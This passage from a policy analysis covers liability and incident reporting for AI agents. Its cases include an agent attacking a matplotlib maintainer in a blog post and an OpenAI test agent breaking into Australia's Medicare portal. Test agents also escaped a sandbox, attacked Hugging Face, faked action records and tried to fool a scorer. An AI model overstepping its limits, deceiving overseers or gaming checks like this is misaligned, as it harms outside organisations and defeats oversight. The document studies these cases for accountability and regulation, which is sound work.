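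| Damages | Civil courts | An identified defendant, harm and usually fault | No lawsuit reported |
| Punishment | Criminal courts | Usually intent or recklessness | No charges reported |

Excluding the Minnesota researchers worked because they had careers and colleagues that depended on good relations with Linux. Exclusion would do little to a hobbyist with a disposable account. In the Matplotlib case, rejecting the agent's code set off the attack.

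Platforms can act faster than courts and don't need to prove intent. GitHub's terms allow an automated account only if a human registers it and accepts responsibility for what it does. The rule is sensible, but opening an account takes little more than a working e-mail address, so a banned operator can easily open another.

Ethics boards have no authority over a private person experimenting at home. They can also miss the problem, as the one in Minnesota did. Any board could usefully treat people whom an agent may contact as research participants, whether or not the researchers collect data about them.

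Criminal law is hard to apply to these cases because the operators, unlike the IT Army's volunteers, seem to have intended no harm. Some politicians have proposed new offences, but these are aimed at developers. A prosecutor might argue that it is reckless to leave an agent running after it has attacked someone, but would still need an offence that covers the attack, and publishing a rude blog post is rarely a crime.

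A civil claim is more realistic. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a person who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the law is narrow. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and the law does not create strict liability (liability without fault). The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that people in the state were already responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

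If Shambaugh sued in California, the operator could not avoid liability by blaming the agent. Shambaugh would still have to show that the post contained false statements of fact, not just opinions such as calling him insecure, and that the operator had been at least careless. The instruction to respond without asking would help him prove carelessness.

### Whether operators should answer for acts they did not order

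The case for holding operators responsible is that they decide what an agent can reach, whether anyone checks its messages and when to switch it off, while the people the agent contacts control none of this. If operators were responsible only for what they had ordered, they would also have a reason not to monitor their agents.

In a paper that Lee and colleagues summarise, legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay go further and suggest that courts could sometimes treat an agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people behind it. A court would weigh how far the agent departed from its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its makers designed it to win trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain and where it was deployed. No court has adopted the test. Courts that applied it carelessly could punish operators most severely for the behaviour that was hardest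 to predict.

Researchers can object that they need to study unpredictable behaviour. AISI argues that it exists to find such behaviour before more capable models are in wide use, and Sage could not have learned how agents pursue vague goals by specifying every step. Strict liability would burden small non-profits and hobbyists most, because they can't absorb a lawsuit as OpenAI can. It could also discourage people from being honest about incidents. Sage published the transcripts that let Willison work out what had happened, and the matplotlib operator came forward after Shambaugh had said he wasn't upset and would accept anonymous contact.

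These objections count against strict liability, but they don't excuse carelessness, because having a person approve each message takes little time. The agent that wrote to Pike had 59 messages in its Sent folder, so a reviewer spending a minute on each would have needed about an hour. Sage would still have learned what the agent tried to send, and could have recruited volunteers to receive the messages if it wanted to study replies. Willison also demands human review. He points out that cutting off the agents' accounts would not have been enough, since an agent with a browser could sign up for e-mail somewhere else.

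Operators should answer for harm they could have prevented with precautions that were reasonable given what people knew at the time. The matplotlib operator could fairly claim that the attack was a surprise, because Shambaugh knew of no earlier case like it, but that does not excuse the next six days. Someone who launches a similar agent now, after several well-publicised incidents, has a weaker claim to surprise even on the first day.

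### Tracing an agent to its operator

None of the people affected in these cases traced an operator who was hiding. AI Village put its name in every message, the Minnesota researchers revealed themselves through their own paper, AISI caught its own agents, and the matplotlib operator came forward voluntarily. Shambaugh had found a few clues to the matplotlib operator's location and background but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt.

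The matplotlib operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no company saw everything it did. A court could order GitHub or a model provider to hand over customer records, but only if they keep them. If an agent runs on a downloaded model at home, there may be no model provider to ask. IST's workshop report *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* explains that today's login and record-keeping systems assume an identifiable person is behind each action.

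Several proposals would give AI agents an identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that attributing an agent's actions to a person or legal entity would help establish trust. A law article, *How to Count AIs*, calls tying every action to a human "thin" identification, and warns that agents can copy, split and merge. A proposal from AI Frontiers would therefore record an agent's ancestry while limiting the personal data an ID collects.

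The abstract of a second, more ambitious law article, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that five established forms of liability all fail when no developer or deployer can be identified. The article proposes six layers of rules modelled on those for vehicles such as aircraft, ships and drones: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability and a power to suspend. Hobby drones are probably the closest comparison, since the United States requires owners to register all but the lightest. But a software agent may leave behind only a disposable account, with nothing like the registration number on a crashed drone. Compulsory insurance would also be excessive for a hobbyist whose agent can only suggest code changes.

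AISI's test exposed a weakness in all these schemes. They identify only agents that present an ID, and AISI's agent posed as several humans. To catch it, GitHub would have had to check the identity of every human user, which would drive away contributors with good reasons to stay anonymous. Under a more modest rule, projects could accept an agent only if a trusted body held its operator's name and would release it under a court order. Honest operators would then be accountable, and maintainers could reject undeclared agents without argument.

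Honest operators would also need a reason to join. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* includes a message from an AI agent that always identifies itself. According to the message, websites block the agent just as they block bots that don't. If that is typical, operators currently gain nothing by labelling their agents.

### Reporting beyond the largest developers

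Rules for reporting AI incidents mostly cover companies that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that this leaves out much of the danger. New York's RAISE Act, for example, defines the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. These thresholds are a poor measure of what an agent can do once someone gives it a browser and an e-mail account. When people run downloaded models themselves, the developer can't see incidents. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration of a worm, powered by publicly available models, that changed its strategy as it spread between devices.

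Under one proposal, the criteria would include an agent's autonomy, tools and setting. The agents in AI Village and the matplotlib case would qualify because they could contact strangers or publish to them without approval, but a program that only sorts its owner's photographs would not qualify.

A legal duty on every hobbyist to report incidents would be almost impossible to enforce, and it could produce the flood of trivial reports that Chowdhury warned about. Matias and Zhang's suggestion to make reporting less burdensome seems more promising for individuals. Platforms such as GitHub could be formally required to report severe incidents, since they hold the account records and see the same agent approach several projects.

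People affected by these incidents also need a way to report them. Pike and Shambaugh publicized their cases by posting about them, and the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) consists of one of Shambaugh's blog posts. Both men had large audiences or the time to investigate, which most maintainers lack. To report an anonymous agent, a maintainer would need FLARE-AI's "unknown" option to cover the operator as well as the model. They would also need a place to list the agent's account names, so that someone could connect the report with others about the same agent.

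## The Medicare portal breach and the rules for reporting AI incidents

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a web portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had discovered the break-in by mid-August but did not tell the agency until September. The Australian government plans to make AI companies report such incidents quickly. American state laws already require some reports, but their thresholds are probably too high to have covered this case.

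### How the news reached the prime minister

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal gives researchers aggregated Medicare statistics. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

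Most of the dates below come from e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The last date comes from Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

| Date (eastern Australia, 2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
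| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the e-mail during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it |
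| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in California.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done and at least another 29 to report it. The company said it spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The first delay is harder to fix with a law, because a reporting deadline normally starts only when a company notices an incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began a review of billions of past test and training runs, during which it found the breach. Australia might never have heard of the breach without that review.

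OpenAI sent its e-mail to an inbox for public reports of security flaws, and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". That inbox is the right place for someone who has found a flaw, but OpenAI also operated the agent that had used it, so Services Australia needed to know that an intruder had been inside its server. Its staff first checked whether the flaw was real, as they would with any report to that inbox, and did not confirm it until 15 September. A telephone call to the agency's incident responders would have been a better start.

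Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way. He had good reason, but his own government then took nine days to pass the news from the inbox to his office. The AI Safety Institute was told only after a ministerial adviser suggested it, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the e-mail arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

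The official accounts also differ over what else the agent did. Marles described its visits to three other government websites as "entirely normal". But according to the timeline drawn from the tabled documents, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. Reporting rules ought to cover failed attempts because they are warning signs, even though they do no damage.

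Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. An embargo made sense while the flaw was open. The case for it was weaker after the portal went offline on 15 September, although staff were still checking their logs. By then, OpenAI had promised to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. If those limits had run from 12 August, even the longer one would have expired on 28 August.

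### Australia's plans

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in early October. He said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that it would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

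A separate review by government agencies produced 18 recommendations, which the government published and accepted on 10 November. It has not released the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the three that matter most here:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider compulsory, time-limited reports of AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.
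- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore protections for AI developers "and others" who disclose incidents and near misses.
- Recommendation 8 asks departments to consider changes to criminal law, including penalties for the worst regulatory breaches and a new "failure to prevent" offence.

The planned reporting rules are weaker than some of the news coverage suggested. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models went rogue. The government announced a duty to notify it "rapidly", along with a regulator that could impose significant penalties. But it has not defined an incident or set a deadline, as the law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Ministers plan to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

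According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the new offence would apply when a model does harm and its developer "fails to take reasonable steps" to stop it. This would avoid the need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wanted to rule out a defence that he compared to claiming nobody knew "the computer was loaded".

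In a case like the Medicare breach, prosecutors would have to show which precautions were reasonable in June. They could point out that an OpenAI team had seen agents accessing the internet against the rules in late May. OpenAI could reply that the Hugging Face attack, which showed how far such behaviour could go, was still three weeks away. The offence as described applies only to developers, so it would not cover someone who carelessly runs another company's model, like the operator in the matplotlib case.

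No one is likely to face charges over the Medicare breach. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The victim, a government agency, could presumably have reported it.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants AI company executives to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. But the threat of prosecution could also discourage executives from having old test records searched. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach through such a search and would have had nothing to report without it.

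Limited-use protection is meant to reduce that risk by restricting how authorities may use information a company gives them. The parliamentary committee's final report recommended that regulators should not be able to penalise a company on the basis of information it was required to hand over, but could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they find. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the report, which makes 46 recommendations and calls for clear reporting deadlines. The distinction between required and independently gathered information would work fairly well in a case like Medicare, where the agency has its own server logs, but would be harder to apply when all the evidence is on the developer's machines.

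### Reporting duties in the United States and Europe

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws that make developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents". All three laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena explain. New York's law applies from 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports.

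| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
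| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The rules differ more in what triggers a report than in their deadlines. If all the rules had applied to the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU code and 27 August in California. Its e-mail of 10 September would have been too late for all three. But the breach injured nobody and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI, so it would almost certainly fall outside the American definition.

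California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to a state office, but does not separately require them to warn the organisation whose systems an agent has entered. A developer could therefore meet the reporting deadline while the victim was still unaware of the intrusion. Services Australia needed the warning more urgently than any regulator did, because its portal remained open to the same attack for almost three months.

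### The Hugging Face breach under the American definition

The shared definition covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm: a death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents caused none of these harms to Hugging Face.

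The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, but it must meet every part of a long test. The table shows how that test applies to the Hugging Face breach, based on the July analysis by Arnold and Llerena and the evidence investigators published in August.

| What the law requires | Evidence from the breach | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring | Agents looked for ways to fool an automated scorer, and some faked records of their actions | Probably |
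| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI was testing attacks on supplied programs, not deception or attacks on a real company | Probably |
| The behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without orders, but caused limited damage and no injuries | Doubtful |

When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The August evidence makes the first requirement easier to meet, but it may still not be met. The agents escaped the test environment by exploiting a software flaw, which defeats a control without deceiving anyone. The monitor they hoped to deceive also seems never to have existed, and a court might not count the attempt.

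The case for the third requirement is the weakest. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach too far removed from mass injury or billion-dollar damage to meet it easily. One could argue that agents able to coordinate an uninstructed attack on one company could also attack a hospital or a power grid, but similar reasoning would apply to most improvements in a model's hacking ability.

California officials concluded that the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The officials' reading of the law is defensible, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI's conduct was lawful. The state's attorney general has since sued the company over the breach under other statutes.

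The result shows that the definition is hard to apply, because someone usually has to investigate before anyone can know whether an agent deceived its developer or what its behaviour implies about future catastrophes. In this case, the investigation required outsiders with access to OpenAI's own transcripts. A company that decides early that an incident falls below the threshold can keep it private, and then nobody else can check that decision. Even when a report is due, the state laws require little more than the date and a short description.

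According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face. The EU's broader reporting trigger helps here, because a serious cybersecurity breach is much easier to recognise than deception that increases catastrophic risk. But the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

### The American practices of October 2026

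On 16 October 2026 the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" for the advanced systems they have in mind. A law-firm summary in the National Law Review sets out their definitions, which are much broader than those in the state laws.

In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

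An incident can count as a control incident even if no one is hurt and the agent deceives no one. The attack on Hugging Face clearly qualifies. So does the Medicare breach, because a request to research health spending implicitly excludes breaking into the server that holds the figures. A failed attempt by an agent to get past its network filter would be a near miss. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that agents were using its package server as a way into other systems. This use of the server was arguably a full control incident.

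"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor any hostile source directed the agent to take the action. Under the practices, an agent counts as instructed if it obeys a command that a criminal hid in a web page, or if someone has planted a back door in the model. These events may still be cybersecurity incidents, but the agent hasn't departed from its orders on its own.

Knowing whether an agent followed a hidden command or attacked without instruction helps the developer choose a repair. For a hidden command, the developer would make the agent better at ignoring instructions from strangers, and for an uninstructed attack, it would examine how it trained and supervised the model. The distinction is less useful for deciding whether to report. The operator may need weeks to learn which happened, so a sensible operator would report first and classify the event later.

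The ten practices fall into five stages. To prepare, operators should assume that agents will find any gap in their defences, give them as little access as possible, and assess the risks before each run or group of runs. To detect trouble, they should monitor the model, its software and the network, place decoys outside the agent's permitted area to reveal an escape, and test the monitors, because an agent may attack them.

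When something goes wrong, operators should shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence, including copies of the model and records of actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the important facts, with help from models of a different family. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach could not get that help because they had only GPT-5.6 Sol.

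Recovery means rebuilding from clean copies and proving that the new controls would have stopped the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July after fixing one flaw, and its agents escaped through another the next day. A replay might not have revealed the second flaw, but the practices also require working monitors and shutdown mechanisms before a restart. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not teach the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it better.

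The last stage covers reports to the affected parties, the government and the public. Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations it used only to reach its final target. They should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. After making any report the law requires, they can voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA.

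The summary recommends that operators have a channel for reports from outsiders. This matters because the first person to notice a runaway agent may be the one it is attacking. The summary also recommends arranging for independent external auditors in advance and having a third party conduct a forensic audit after an incident. It sets no time limit for answering outside reports. Services Australia had a channel for them but took a day and a half to open OpenAI's e-mail. The summary also has no rule about who chooses the auditor.

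The practices have no legal force, but the lawyers who summarised them expect courts, insurers and contract negotiators to use them to judge whether conduct was reasonable. That seems likely for later incidents. A court would find it harder to apply them to the summer's breaches, which happened months before the agencies wrote the practices down.

### GovAI's proposals and the cost of reporting too much

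Kara's brief for GovAI contains seven proposals for American states and the EU:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbors for early and candid reports.
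7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second proposal has the best evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare while OpenAI was testing them, and the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar failure in its own exercise. Arnold and Llerena also want the rules to cover models that the public can't use, because they expect the most capable systems to run inside companies first, often with fewer safeguards.

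Near misses are harder, because the number of reports could become very large. Suppose a developer runs its agents two billion times a year and one run in a million contains a near miss. If an official spends three hours on each of the resulting 2,000 reports, the work takes 6,000 hours, or between three and four full-time staff. If a looser definition counts one run in 100,000, the office needs about 35 people for a single developer. These figures are invented, apart from the scale of the runs, which OpenAI has put in the billions. With that many reports, officials might overlook the one that mattered, as OpenAI's own staff did with the alert of 27 June.

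This is a reason to vary the form of the report, but not to ignore near misses altogether. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, which companies could combine and anonymise. For urgent cases, a law could require a short notice first and a full account once the company has dealt with the incident. A quarterly table of near misses, grouped by type, would show that agents kept attacking the same kind of control without overwhelming the regulator with individual cases.

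Arnold and Llerena think even events like the Hugging Face breach may allow a more relaxed timetable. That is reasonable for the full report to a regulator, but not for warning the victim, who may need to cancel stolen credentials and fix an open flaw. Operators should warn a victim as soon as they have reason to believe an agent got into its systems, even if they haven't finished checking the facts.

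Preserving data is a cheaper proposal and supports several of the others, since investigators can't study logs that a company has deleted. OpenAI could trace the June breach in August only because it still had the records. Storage costs money, and old transcripts may contain personal information, so the rules would need an expiry date for records of runs without incidents.

Independent investigations cost more and need people with rare skills. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where its government will find them. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining a narrow set of questions about one incident. If every near miss led to an inquiry like that, the few qualified people would have no time for serious cases. GovAI limits the proposal to sufficiently serious events, and much depends on how a legislature defines them. A clear first case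 to include would be an agent entering an outside organisation's systems without permission.

Safe harbors for companies let the public learn more about failures in exchange for some of its power to punish them. For decades, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. But those pilots are individuals whose mistakes put their own lives at risk, while an AI company may profit from testing too fast. A safe harbor should therefore cover what a company reports promptly and fully, and end if the company conceals something or lets the same failure happen again.

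Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face, which didn't know for days whose agents had attacked it. It would also help with incidents that no one reports, because victims could identify the developer without waiting for it to come forward. A labelling scheme would still miss agents that hide their origin, so developers would also have to check their own logs against victims' evidence.

Some companies would still decide that they would lose less by staying silent than by reporting. According to GovAI, the public has learned about recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already require reports. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in regulation.

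### When to tell another government

OpenAI's agent was under an American company's control when it broke into an Australian server. The American state laws send reports to state offices, which had no obvious reason to contact the Australian government. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws even restrict officials from passing on what they learn about companies' internal use of models. The EU can legally share confidential information with other countries if it first makes an agreement with them.

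These cases suggest three circumstances that would justify telling a foreign government directly. The first is when an agent enters a public body's systems or a service that people depend on. The second is when an agent may still be active abroad or has left copies or passwords there. Third, governments should hear about a flaw that an agent has exploited if the same software runs in their countries, as national response teams did with PHP. Low-impact incidents should be reported too. Services Australia rated its breach as low impact, but the directorate that protects government networks still needed to know that an AI agent could get in.

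The warning should go to the country's national response team or cyber security agency as well as to the victim. In Australia that would have meant e-mailing the Signals Directorate on 10 September, five days before it heard from Services Australia. The parliamentary committee suggests using the network of national AI safety institutes to evaluate companies that train their models abroad. The network could also pass on technical details about a model's behaviour, but an institute that works only office hours would make a poor emergency contact.

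### Where an outsider can report an incident

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as developers. Each report must explain why the event qualifies. An outsider can do that after a death or injury, but is unlikely to know whether a model deceived its developer or whether OpenAI had designed a test to elicit the behaviour. Reports from outsiders would be more useful if the office asked only what they had seen.

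She can also write to the developer, if she knows who is responsible, or to CERT/CC. FLARE-AI can prepare one report for several recipients, though none has to act on it. If an agent is attacking her own organisation, the national response team and the police are better places to start, because the people who run a flaw-reporting inbox may check it only once a day. Burke has said that attackers now exploit a new flaw about ten hours after someone detects it. If he is right, a daily check is too slow for any report of this kind.

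The law protects insiders better than outsiders. SB 53 prevents developers from punishing employees who report serious dangers, if their jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act relies on the general whistleblower directive, which covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, trainees and unpaid volunteers. A volunteer who helps an organisation respond to an incident might therefore have protection, while a hobbyist who spots the same agent from home would not. Australia's fourth recommendation could close that gap if "others" includes people with no connection to the company.

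An outsider who only describes what an agent did to her faces little legal risk, but the risk rises if she investigates. Suppose a maintainer receives malicious code from an agent, finds a public folder where the agent stores its files, and sees a password there for another company's server. She can save the agent's messages and tell the server's owner that the password has leaked. If she uses the password to see how far the agent got, she is entering someone else's system without permission. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research covers testing for a security flaw, but it probably doesn't cover following an intruder.
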